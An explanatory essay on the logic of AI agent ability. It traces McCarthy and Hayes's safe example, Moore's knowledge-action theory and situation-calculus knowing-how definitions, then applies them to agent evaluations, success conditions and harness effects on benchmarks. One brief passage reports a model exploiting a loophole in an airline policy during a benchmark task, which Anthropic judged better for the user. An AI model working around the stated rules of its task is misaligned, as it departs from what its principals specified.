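# Assessing whether an AI agent can achieve a specified goal: whose knowledge and which verification methods count

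## Agents, goals and three meanings of "can"

An AI agent is a computer system that acts in pursuit of a goal, for example by editing files, steering a robot arm or booking a flight. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know whether a given agent can reach a given goal, and computer scientists and logicians have studied what that question means since the 1960s. The question is difficult mostly because "can" has three meanings. It may mean that some course of action open to the agent would work, that the agent knows which course would work, or that the agent would find such a course and follow it if given the goal. One of these claims may be true when another is false, because a person who examines the agent from outside may know what would work when the agent does not.

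A combination safe shows the difference. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a logical notation for actions and their results, the situation calculus, and used it to describe how a person opens a safe. With an ordinary safe, the person must be at the safe and have a key that fits. With a combination safe the rule is shorter:

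`fits2(c, sf) ∧ at(p, sf, s) → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, c), s))`

McCarthy and Hayes give a rule that if a person at a safe dials its combination, the safe is open in the resulting situation. They deliberately don't require the person to know the combination, because dialing the right number opens the safe even if the person does it by luck. Suppose the combination is 34125. An evaluator who knows this can prove that an action available to the person opens the safe, but a person who doesn't know the number has no feasible way to act on the proof.

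To bring p's knowledge in, McCarthy and Hayes added a term for p's idea of the combination. They counted "dial the combination of the safe" as infeasible for p, who might not know what the combination is, and "dial p's idea of the combination" as feasible. From the feasible action alone nobody can prove that the safe opens, since p's idea may be wrong. The proof goes through once one adds a premise:

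`idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)`

The paper uses this equation to express that p knows the number. Feasibility therefore depends on how the action p must take is described. Both descriptions may pick out the same turns of the dial, but p can follow only one of them as an instruction. McCarthy and Hayes themselves considered such terms ad hoc, and later logicians replaced them with a general definition of knowledge-dependent ability.

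### From a vague goal to a checkable one

The agent is the system whose ability is being assessed, and its environment is everything else that it can affect or that can affect it. A success condition is the exact state that counts as reaching the goal, including limits on time, cost and permitted means. McCarthy and Hayes treat it as a condition that each state of the world either meets or does not, such as "The box is under the bananas".

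A strategy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation the agent may meet. It can be a single action or a program with loops, like the paper's directions for getting home from the office: walk 17 blocks south, turn right, then walk until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". The strategy doesn't include the number of blocks in the last stretch, because the walker reads the signs on the way. In general, Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, defines a strategy π as assigning to each state of information I one of the actions available there, π(I) ∈ Alt(I). Because the action depends on the agent's information, two situations that the agent cannot tell apart get the same action. A person who does not know the combination is in the same state of information whatever the combination is. "Dial 34125" is a strategy for that person,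 and it happens to work, but "dial the right number" is not, because it would require different actions in the same state of information.

People seldom state goals as success conditions. A traveller might ask an agent to "get me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses flight booking to separate an agent's closing message from the outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. So the evaluator first specifies that the database must contain one reservation to Lisbon, for Friday, in the traveller's name. The evaluator then adds limits. The fare must be below 200 euros, the reservation must exist within ten minutes, the payment must come from the card that the traveller supplied, and nobody else's booking may change.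 Each condition rules out a "success" that the traveller would not accept. A grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt met the success condition) can then look up whether these conditions hold.

Anthropic's test for a well-specified success condition is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict of pass or fail. A condition can fail good work or pass bad work. Suppose a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks in one particular folder. The agent may then write a perfect script and fail. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found this flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ2-bench. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. *A Conceptual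 Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying confusion as one between an evaluation criterion, the quality that makes a response good, and the metric that stands in for it. An evaluator who treats them as the same thing can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate. A claim about ability always refers to the written condition, and showing that this condition captures what the user wanted requires a separate argument.

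Anthropic also advises evaluators to write a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. Like the evaluator's proof about the safe, this shows that something would work, but not whether the agent under test has the tools to produce that output or would ever find it.

### Three meanings of "can" for a program

After discussing people, McCarthy and Hayes consider programs, which can inspect all of their own memory and even slowly simulate what they would do. They list three possible meanings of the claim that a program can achieve a goal.

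1. A working subprogram exists. It would fit in memory, and it would achieve the goal if it were there and had control. The program need not know the subprogram, or know that there is one. Any knowledge involved is the evaluator's, and the claim may be true when nobody knows it.
2. The program's stored information supports a proof. A working subprogram exists, and it follows from what is in memory, by a proof that the program is capable of checking, that this subprogram will achieve the goal. Here the knowledge has to be in the program, at least as raw material. The program may never have drawn the conclusion.
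3. The program's standard problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if the program ever accepted the goal as a subgoal. This is a prediction. The person who makes it needs to know something about the procedure, and the program itself may hold no prior belief about whether it will succeed.

Suppose a robot is in front of the safe with no information about the combination. A working subprogram exists, since a few lines of code that turn the dial to 34125 would fit in the robot's memory, but nothing in memory supports a proof that those lines would work. If the robot's memory also contains the fact that the combination is 273 times 125, the number follows by a calculation the robot can check, even if it has never done the multiplication. Its problem-solving procedure might still not do the multiplication when somebody asks it to open the safe, though it probably would for a calculation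 this easy. In chess, the procedure often fails because the rules and the position may together imply a forced mate that the program's search does not reach before its clock runs out.

The paper describes two imaginary programs that illustrate this gap. The reasoning program searches for a strategy it can prove will work and executes it when it finds one. The Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me", checks the steps of a proof that the experimenter presents, instead of searching for one itself, and acts once it is convinced. It can therefore have all the information it needs to achieve a goal, yet never achieve it unless someone who already has the proof presents it.

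If an agent's memory supports a proof that some subprogram works, or if its search would find a working subprogram, then a working subprogram exists. Neither condition implies the other, because a search can miss a proof that memory supports, and it can also find a working subprogram by a guess or a rule of thumb, without a proof that it works. Language models that write correct code without proving it correct are probably the most common example of the second case today.

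Two terms used from here on are close to meanings on this list. An agent has objective ability when a strategy available to it would reach the goal, whether or not it knows this. Objective ability corresponds to the claim that a working subprogram exists. An agent has epistemic ability when it knows that following a particular strategy will reach the goal, and knows at each step which action the strategy prescribes. Stored information that supports a proof is not quite enough, because the robot that has not yet multiplied 273 by 125 does not know what to dial. "Capability" is a loose, general word for what a system can do, so anyone using it has to specify which kind of ability they mean.

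Knowing that one can achieve a goal is not enough for epistemic ability either. McCarthy (2000) gives the example of a chess problem in a newspaper. A reader who is told that there is a checkmate in three moves knows that he could give checkmate, and so that a winning strategy exists, but he may not yet know which strategy wins.

Chess also gives Werner his example of whose knowledge is at stake. He separates the strategies that are logically open to an agent A, the set Π, from those that A can actually generate with its know-how and limited capacities, the set Δ. A objectively can bring about α if some strategy in Π leads to α in every course of events compatible with that strategy, whatever other agents do:

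`A o-can α if and only if ∃π ∈ Π such that α holds in every K ∈ π*`

Here π* is the set of courses of events that the strategy π allows. For what Werner calls subjective ability, the strategy has to come from Δ. Boris, an average player, has a winning strategy against the grandmaster Bobby in Π but not in Δ. "Boris can win" is therefore true on the objective reading, but of the two players only Bobby is in a position to assert it, because he knows the strategy that would beat him. Werner concedes that Δ conflates being able to generate a plan with realising that one can, and an agent may have the first without the second. His subjective ability is thus weaker than epistemic ability.

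### Where to draw the agent's boundary

All of this assumes that we can say which strategies are open to an agent, which depends on where the agent stops and its environment begins. McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a system of small deterministic machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine p can do, they disconnect its output lines and replace them with inputs that an outsider sets at will. They say that can(p, π, s) holds, where π now stands for a condition on the state of the system, if some sequence of signals on those lines, starting from situation s, eventually brings the system into a state that satisfies π. This definition ignores the internal workings of p, even though they determine which signals p actually sends.

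Their example has three machines, all of which start in state 0. Machine 1 sends 2 while its own state is 0, and 1 after that. Machine 2 adds to its state the signal from machine 1 plus twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 3, left to itself, always sends 0. Machine 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2 at the first step, and since it only adds, it will never be in state 1. Yet machine 1 can put it in state 1, because it would have done so by sending 1 first instead of 2. Machine 3 cannot, because the 2 from machine 1 arrives whatever machine 3 sends. McCarthy later described machine 1's position as can "but won't". Even a deterministic machine can have abilities that it never uses, and an observer cannot discover them just by watching it run.

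The definition needs more care when signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose the owner of the safe changes the combination every morning and pins the new number to the wall, and the lock allows one attempt a day. No sequence of outputs fixed in advance would open the safe whatever the combination, but a machine that reads the wall would open it every time. McCarthy and Hayes define a notion of "can" for each case. In the stricter sense, can-a, p can achieve a goal if a single sequence of outputs reaches it whatever the inputs. In the looser sense, can-b, the outputs may depend on the inputs, and p can achieve the goal if some machine put in its place would reach it whatever the inputs. In 1969 they did not know which was preferable; McCarthy later thought both likely to be useful.

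Under either notion, ability depends on the agent's place in the system. If a stupider robot with the same arm and camera replaced the robot at the safe, what "it" can do would stay the same. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive when applied to people, and they make it less so by moving the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system inwards.

If we separate a person from the world at the joints, so that any sequence of joint movements is available, we can sensibly ask whether he fits through a hole, but we must also say that he can jump over a building, since some movement of the joints would achieve it. If we instead make the cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, the limits of his muscles matter. He can no longer jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, because suitable nerve signals would keep him upright. The ordinary sense of "can" requires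 a cut around an imagined "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, where all the person's knowledge of particular facts is held. In this sense, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, although he can dial those particular digits. As with the safe, knowledge limits what a person can do only when it lies outside the part whose outputs we may choose freely. McCarthy granted that the organ of will has no precise definition and presumably matches no specific part of the brain.

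One could keep narrowing the meaning of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, which would make the word superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can". But they defend one way of dividing the world into agents. They imagine a Martian who looks at a meeting and counts all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another. They reply that a head interacts far more closely with its own body than with other heads, and they support this with a counting argument. Very few systems can be split into two parts that interact little, so a system that can be split this way is unlikely to have a second, equally good split. They conclude that our usual division into people and things has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

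*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues instead that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries. It cites a result from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, showing that even the optimal policy changes with the boundary. The 1969 argument still looks persuasive for people, but it is weaker for software, because engineers deliberately build programs out of modules with narrow interfaces, and each interface is a plausible place to draw the boundary.

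### A bare model and a model in its harness

A language model on its own turns text into text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures that run in a loop. The first builds the context, which is the text the model receives on that turn. The model then produces an action by sampling from a probability distribution over responses. The second procedure executes the action in the environment, collects the result and updates the stored state. The third determines when to stop. On this definition, an agent is the model and harness together, and Anthropic uses the word in the same way.

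If the boundary between agent and environment is drawn at the model's output, the agent has the objective ability to achieve a goal whenever some sequence of outputs would achieve it. A model can in principle emit any text, so if its harness passes commands to a computer, this ability covers everything that anybody could do from that keyboard. A very poor model in the same harness would have the same ability, so objective ability in this sense describes the harness and the computer. A strong model differs from a poor one in whether it would find the right text, which is the claim about search. Because the model's responses are draws from a distribution, that claim takes the form of a reliability, the probability that the agent succeeds on a single attempt under stated conditions.

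Where we draw the agent's boundary also determines what the agent knows. Suppose the safe's combination, 34125, is in a file that the harness copies into the context on every turn. The model with its harness knows the combination, but the bare model does not. If the file is deleted, the agent can no longer open the safe, even though the model hasn't changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model has access only to the part of the stored state that the harness selects for it, and keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness puts it back.

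This was the issue in a dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product with its own settings, so it had an interest in the result. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

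By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. At the same setting it scores 98.6% in a harness that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories, and its best score there was 99.9%, at a lower setting. ARC Prize says the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. If so, a winning strategy was open to the model in both harnesses, and the 36-point gap reflects whether it found one. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as a comparison of models under one interface and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which seems right.

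ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and execute code. Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games, and ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. If the agent is defined as the model alone, those solvers count as part of the environment, even though the model had just written them.

How much the harness matters in general is less clear than these cases suggest. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models differed by 4.9 percentage points in one shared harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. On the office-style tasks of *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% in one harness and 69.8% in another, but GLM-5.1's results hardly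 changed. Wang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how good the answers were on questions that all the compared agents answered.

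Other papers find that the harness has a smaller effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports a rise from 49.0% to 73.2% on a coding benchmark when a newer Claude model replaced an older one in the same harness, while the Claude Opus 4 generation scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness mainly affected token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (units of text) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. This matters if the success condition includes a budget, because a cap of two million tokens per task would turn the difference in token use into a difference in ability. No single figure for the harness's share applies generally, because the share depends on how much the chosen models and harnesses differ.

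The harness can even completely hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) grades setups by how critical decisions are divided between the harness and the model. Strong and weak models tie when the harness performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates, but their differences appear when the model has to do everything.

A usable claim therefore specifies the agent as fully as the goal. Carro and colleagues divide the agent's description into the system's identity (name, version, architecture where known, and any further training) and its operational context (means of access, settings, tools, and the budget of tokens or queries). The claim "GPT-6 Astra can solve ARC-AGI-3" omits nearly all of these details. Other people can identify the agent and check the claim if it is written as "GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting,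 in the Standard harness, with only its own notes as memory, scores 62.7% on the semi-private games."

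## Ability that requires the agent to know which action works

McCarthy and Hayes needed a special term for a person's idea of a safe's combination to explain why someone who does not know the combination cannot open the safe. Robert Moore, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wanted such results to follow from general principles. In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) starts by observing that most work on planning assumed complete knowledge of the problem. An agent with incomplete knowledge must also work out whether it has the information that a plan requires and what it could do to get the information it lacks.

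Moore's main thesis is that the knowledge an action requires is knowing what action to take. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985), a project report that reprints the theory in full, illustrates this with a telephone call. A person may know that he has to dial Smith's number to call Smith, and he may know how to dial numbers in general. He still does not know what to do if he cannot tell whether Smith's number is 221-1111 or 221-1112.

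### Knowing which action a description picks out

Moore describes an agent's knowledge by the possible worlds, or states of affairs, that are compatible with it. The agent knows that P if P is true in all of these worlds. If a person has no idea what a lock's combination is, it is 34125 in some compatible worlds and 34126 in others. "Dial the combination" therefore refers to different turns of the dial in different worlds, but "dial 34125" is a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every world. To carry out an action, the agent has to know a rigid designator for it, which Moore compares to a computer program that an interpreter can execute as it stands.

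In the simplest case, his condition for ability is this:

`∃x KNOW(A, x = ACT ∧ RES(DO(A, ACT), P)) → CAN(A, ACT, P)`

DO(A, ACT) is the event of agent A performing the action ACT, and RES(E, P) means that event E can happen and that P would be true afterwards. A can achieve P by performing ACT if there is a particular action x such that A knows that x is ACT and that P would be true after he performed x.

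Suppose A knows that the combination is 34125. In every world compatible with his knowledge, dialing 34125 is the same action as dialing the combination, and it opens the safe. Dialing 34125 can therefore serve as x, so A can open the safe. If A doesn't know the combination, he still knows that dialing it would open the safe, but no single action opens it in every world compatible with his knowledge.

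Everyday actions also require the agent to know which action fits the description. A robot told to "Move my favorite block back to its original position" may not know what to do, just as it may not when told to "Dial the combination of the safe". According to Moore, people notice this requirement with safes and telephones only because, in those cases, they don't usually presume that the agent has the knowledge.

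For a plan with several steps, Moore requires that the agent know what to do first and know that it will know what to do at each later step. Requiring the agent to know every action in advance would be too strict. A person who has a safe's combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialing, although he could not name the combination at the start.

For plans that contain an "if", Moore's earlier work had to stipulate separately that the agent must know whether the condition is true. Moore and colleagues explain that this requirement follows from the later theory, because a plan there is a description of a sequence of actions, and an agent that doesn't know whether the condition holds doesn't know which sequence the plan describes.

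### A definition that covers every strategy

Moore's CAN relates an agent to a goal and one named plan. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) defines the ability to achieve a goal φ by some strategy, without naming which one. It also closes a gap in Moore's axioms, which do not rule out that an agent knows how to execute a program that repeats one action forever, even though nobody can finish such a program.

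They use a version of McCarthy and Hayes's situation calculus with a single agent. A situation s is a state of the world, and do(a, s) is the situation that results when the agent performs action a in s. The notation s ≤ s′ means that some sequence of possible actions, perhaps an empty one, leads from s to s′. The agent's uncertainty enters through a relation K, where K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks the world could be in situation s′. Such an s′ is an alternative to s. The agent knows φ if φ holds in every alternative:

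`Know(φ, s) := ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ(s′))`

Inside Know, *now* stands for each alternative in turn. For example, Know(Open(now), s) means that the safe is open in every alternative to s.

A strategy is an action selection function σ, which assigns one action to each situation. It may assign different actions to two situations that look the same to the agent, so a strategy in this wide sense isn't yet something the agent can follow. The first formula describes where σ leads, whatever the agent knows:

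`OnPath(σ, s, s′) := s ≤ s′ ∧ ∀a ∀s* (s < do(a, s*) ≤ s′ → σ(s*) = a)`

In words, a sequence of actions leads from s to s′, and each action in it is the one that σ prescribes at that point. Knowledge comes in with the next formula:

`CanGet(φ, σ, s) := ∃s′ (OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Know(φ, s′) ∧ ∀s* [s ≤ s* < s′ → ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s*)])`

The agent can get to φ by following σ if the path of σ reaches some situation s′ where the agent knows that φ holds, and if at every situation s* before that there is an action a that the agent knows to be the one σ prescribes. Ability is then a short step away:

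`Can(φ, s) := ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)`

There is a strategy σ such that the agent knows, in s, that it can reach φ by following σ. This condition formalizes epistemic ability, apart from two details discussed below.

### Two doors

Lespérance and colleagues introduce their definition with an agent in front of two doors. It knows that one door hides a treasure and the other a monster, but not which is which. Consider this plan:

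`if TreasureBehindDoor1 then goThrough(Door1) else goThrough(Door2)`

The plan is correct by the usual standard for programs, because it ends and leaves the agent with the treasure. But the agent can't execute the plan, because it has no way to evaluate the test. The shorter plan `goThrough(DoorToTreasure)` also leads to the treasure, but the agent can't execute that one either, because it doesn't know which action the words stand for.

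To apply the definition, call the initial situation s₁ if the treasure is behind door 1 and s₂ if it is behind door 2. In either situation, both are alternatives for the agent. Assume that meeting the monster ends the attempt, and that anyone who goes through a door immediately sees what is there.

| Strategy | Result in s₁ | Result in s₂ | Does the agent know the prescribed action at each step? |
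|---|---|---|---|
| Take door 1 | treasure | monster | yes |
| Take door 2 | monster | treasure | yes |
| Take the door that hides the treasure | treasure | treasure | no |
| Look through the window, then take the door that hides the treasure | treasure | treasure | yes |

"Take door 1" is easy to follow, but it fails in s₂, so the agent does not know that it works. "Take the door that hides the treasure" reaches the goal in both situations, but it prescribes door 1 in s₁ and door 2 in s₂. The agent does not know which action this strategy prescribes, so CanGet is false. Without a window, no strategy passes, so Can is false.

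Now suppose that one of the doors has a window. The last strategy in the table prescribes looking first in both s₁ and s₂. If the agent sees the treasure behind door 1, it can rule out every situation in which the treasure is elsewhere, and in all the remaining situations the strategy prescribes door 1. The agent can work this out before it looks, so it already knows that this strategy will get it to the treasure, although it doesn't know which door it will take.

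The same pattern holds for every goal. On the simplifying assumption that all actions are always possible, Lespérance and colleagues prove:

`Can(φ, s) ≡ Know(φ, s) ∨ ∃a Know(Can(φ, do(a, now)), s)`

An agent can achieve φ exactly when it already knows that φ holds, or when there is an action after which it knows it will be able to achieve φ. This equivalence cannot serve by itself as a simpler definition of ability, because it would also hold if Can were true of every agent in every situation.

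### Knowing that some strategy works

Everything in the definition of Can depends on the order of its first two symbols. If they change places, the result is a weaker claim:

`Know(∃σ CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)`

The agent in front of the doors satisfies this formula even without a window. The strategy "take door 1" gets it to the treasure in s₁, and "take door 2" does so in s₂, so some strategy works in each state the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows that a working strategy exists, but it doesn't know which strategy works. Philosophers call the weaker knowledge, that some strategy works, *de dicto* (about a statement), and the stronger knowledge, of a particular strategy that it works, *de re* (about a thing).

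The distinction is older than its use for plans. Moore adapts an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "Ralph knows that someone is a spy". Ralph may know only that there are spies, or he may know that a particular person is a spy. On the first reading, every possible world compatible with Ralph's knowledge contains a spy, but not necessarily the same one. On the second, the same person is a spy in all of those worlds. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use separate symbols for having a strategy and for knowing how. In their example, an agent comes to a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. The agent knows that it has a strategy for reaching prosperity without knowing how to get there.

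It's easy to get this wrong in a formal system, because the result depends on what counts as a strategy. Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, describes a game in which player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, player B then chooses 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. Once A has chosen, B knows that a winning move exists but not which move it is. In Belardinelli's notation, `K_B ∃y_B X win_B` should therefore be true and `∃y_B K_B X win_B` false, where K_B means "B knows that", y_B is a strategy for B, and X means "at the next step". But his definition lets a strategy depend on the complete state of the game, including A's secret choice. "Choose the number that A did not choose" then counts as a single strategy that wins in both states B cannot tell apart, so the second formula is also true.

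To get the intended result, B's strategies must be uniform, which is the logicians' term for Werner's condition that the agent takes the same action in situations it cannot tell apart. Logicians impose this restriction in different places. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) allows all strategies and provides formulas to express that a particular one is uniform. Lespérance and colleagues also allow all strategies, but a clause in CanGet excludes the unusable ones by requiring the agent to know the prescribed action at each step.

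The agent needs one uniform strategy that works in all the situations it cannot tell apart, not just some uniform strategy for each situation. Suppose it knows that one of two doors is correct, but not which. "Take door 1" and "take door 2" are both uniform strategies, and the agent knows that one of them works, but neither works in both situations. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) finds this condition in several logics of know-how that otherwise disagree about what a strategy is.

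A usable strategy must also prescribe actions that the agent can carry out in every situation it considers possible. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, surgery is certain to cure the pain, but pills may do nothing. If the doctor has no test for the allergy, "give pills" is uniform but may fail, and "operate" is unavailable in one of the two situations he can't tell apart. With a test, he knows how to cure the pain. He tests first, then operates if the result is positive and gives pills if it is negative.

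Fervari and colleagues also show that an agent may know how to achieve p and how to achieve q without knowing how to achieve both together, because the two strategies may be incompatible. In their example, someone who knows how to get drunk and how to drive doesn't thereby know how to drive when drunk. An evaluator who has established each ability separately therefore still has to establish that the agent knows how to achieve both together.

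### Smart and dumb execution

Some programs leave choices to the agent. Lespérance and colleagues give the agent at the doors a looser program: look through the window, pick a door, go through it, and be at the treasure. An agent that thinks ahead will use what it saw to pick the door that satisfies the last clause, while one that picks arbitrarily may end up with the monster. Whether an agent knows how to execute a program therefore depends partly on how it makes such choices.

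The formal treatment starts from a notion of executability. CanExec(δ, σ, s) means that the program δ ends when the agent executes it from situation s and settles the open choices according to σ, and that at every point on the way the agent knows either that the program has ended or which action comes next. Smart and dumb knowing how are then:

`SKH(δ, s) := ∃σ Know(CanExec(δ, σ, now), s)`

`DKH(δ, s) := ∀σ [∀s′ ∃x Know(σ(now) = x, s′) → CanExec(δ, σ, s)]`

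Smart knowing how requires at least one specific way of settling the program's choices that the agent knows it can execute. Dumb knowing how requires every way of settling the choices to work, as long as the agent always knows which option it is taking, so the agent can pick arbitrarily and still finish. A dumb agent at the doors can execute "look; if the treasure is behind door 1, take door 1, otherwise take door 2", but not "look, pick a door, and be at the treasure".

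If a program leaves no choices open, thinking ahead makes no difference. For such programs, Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent has smart knowing how exactly when it knows that it has dumb knowing how. Even the smartest agent cannot execute the "if" plan for the doors without a window, because it lacks a fact that deliberation cannot supply.

The formula for dumb knowing how has no Know in front of CanExec, so an agent may be able to execute a program without knowing that it can. The paper's example is a program that senses whether P is true and then does nothing for as long as P is false. Suppose somebody tells a robot to read a gauge and then wait for as long as it shows zero. Waiting doesn't change the gauge, so if it shows zero, the robot will wait forever. The gauge actually shows 5, so the robot reads it and finishes without waiting. The robot knew what to do at every step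 and was able to execute the program from the start. But it could not have known that it was able to until it read the gauge, which for all it knew showed zero, whereas a bystander who could already see the gauge did know.

At the other extreme is a program that contains almost no instructions:

`Achieve(φ) := while ¬Know(φ) do πa a`

The symbol πa a means "pick any action a and do it", so the program amounts to "until you know that the goal holds, do something". Lespérance and colleagues prove that Can(φ, s) is equivalent to smart knowing how for Achieve(φ). An agent that reasons perfectly and can reach a goal needs only to be given the goal. Somebody has to do the planning for a less capable executor. The paper also describes a very simple plan language that Levesque proposed in 1996, in which a program can branch only on the result of the sensing action it has just performed. An agent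 always knows how to execute a plan in this language, and the language can still express a plan for every effectively achievable goal.

### When somebody else has the knowledge

To delegate a task, one agent needs another to have dumb knowing how. Lespérance and colleagues describe an agent A that works out a plan for one of its goals, makes sure that agent B knows how to execute the plan dumbly, and asks B to do it. If B complies, the execution ends and A's goal is achieved. B need not know that it can execute the plan, because it can trust A about that. The definition also doesn't require B to know what the plan is for.

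The evaluator at the safe can supply the knowledge the robot lacks by telling it to dial 34125. The robot has to know which movements this instruction refers to, and the evaluator has to know that those movements open the safe. If he says "dial the combination" instead, he has not passed on what he knows. Another party may also be able to supply what is missing when an agent has only *de dicto* knowledge. In an example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), the British learn from an intelligence report that they have a strategy to save a convoy, but not what the strategy is. The Russians may be able to tell them, since they presumably know where their own mines are.

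A person who delegates a task doesn't always need to know which action works. An adviser who has never seen the two doors, and doesn't know where the treasure is, can tell the agent to look through the window first and then take the door with the treasure. The adviser must know that the agent will have found out where the treasure is by the time it has to choose, and must make sure that the instructions don't leave the agent any choice it could get wrong.

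Knowledge may also be spread across a group. If one robot knows that the combination begins with 341 and another knows that it ends with 25, neither knows how to open the safe, but together they have all the information. Naumov and Tao study this case using distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members. The two robots still have to exchange their digits before either can dial the combination.

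The prompt in a language model test affects whose knowledge the test measures. If the prompt only describes the goal, a model that reaches it must have found a strategy itself. If the prompt lists the steps, success shows that the model can execute them, but perhaps only the prompt's author knew that they lead to the goal. Success with listed steps still supports a claim about the agent's ability if the harness supplies the same list whenever people use the agent.

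### Whether the agent must know that it has succeeded

The definition of CanGet requires the agent to end in a situation where it knows that the goal holds, which is a stronger condition than the goal merely holding. For many strategies this makes no difference. For example, an agent that knows that three particular steps lead to the goal, and remembers taking them, can infer that it has reached the goal.

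The difference appears when the agent doesn't know how many steps it needs. Suppose a robot tries all 100,000 five-digit combinations in order and cannot see or feel whether the safe has opened. If the lock stays open after the right number, the robot will know after the last attempt that the safe is open, so it can open the safe in the sense of the definition. If the next wrong number locks the safe again, the robot may open it with 34125, not notice, and lock it by trying 34126, so it cannot open the safe in that sense. Lespérance and colleagues likewise prove that an agent cannot fell a tree, in their sense, if it doesn't know how many strokes the tree needs and cannot check whether it is down.

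Whether this verdict is right depends on the robot's purpose. If someone is waiting to empty the safe as soon as it opens, the robot's ignorance does no harm, and it seems odd to deny that the robot can open the safe. If the robot has to take out the contents itself, it must know when to stop dialing. The knowledge requirement therefore fits best in the success condition, where an evaluator can include it or leave it out. For example, "the safe is open at some moment within the hour" leaves it out, while "the safe is open when the robot reports that it has finished" normally requires the robot to recognise success.

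Fervari and colleagues make the same demand, and in their logic it yields the axiom that an agent that knows how to achieve φ also knows how to reach a state in which it knows that φ. They consider this reasonable for agents that never forget, but give a counterexample for those that do. If drunk people don't know that they are drunk, a sober person may know how to get drunk without knowing how to reach a state in which he knows that he is drunk. Language-model agents can also forget. If the harness drops old messages, an agent that has sent a payment may no longer know that it has, and may send it again.

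### Perfect reasoning and false belief

In all these systems, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, because those consequences are true in every possible world compatible with its knowledge. A robot told only that the combination is 273 times 125 therefore counts as knowing the combination before it multiplies the numbers. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows the rules of chess counts as able to win every position that is a forced win, since the winning strategy works in every world compatible with the rules. The definition doesn't account for the computation needed to find that strategy.

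Moore was aware of this and called perfect reasoning the epistemological version of the "frictionless case" in physics. He recommended assuming by default that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, and withdrawing that assumption when there is stronger evidence against it. His colleague Kurt Konolige developed a more realistic model, in which an agent has initial beliefs and a deduction process that derives some of their consequences but not necessarily all.

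Assuming that the agent reasons perfectly makes negative verdicts about its ability more reliable than positive ones. If a perfect reasoner with the agent's information would not know which door to take, the actual agent does not know either. But the actual agent may have failed to draw a conclusion that a perfect reasoner would draw.

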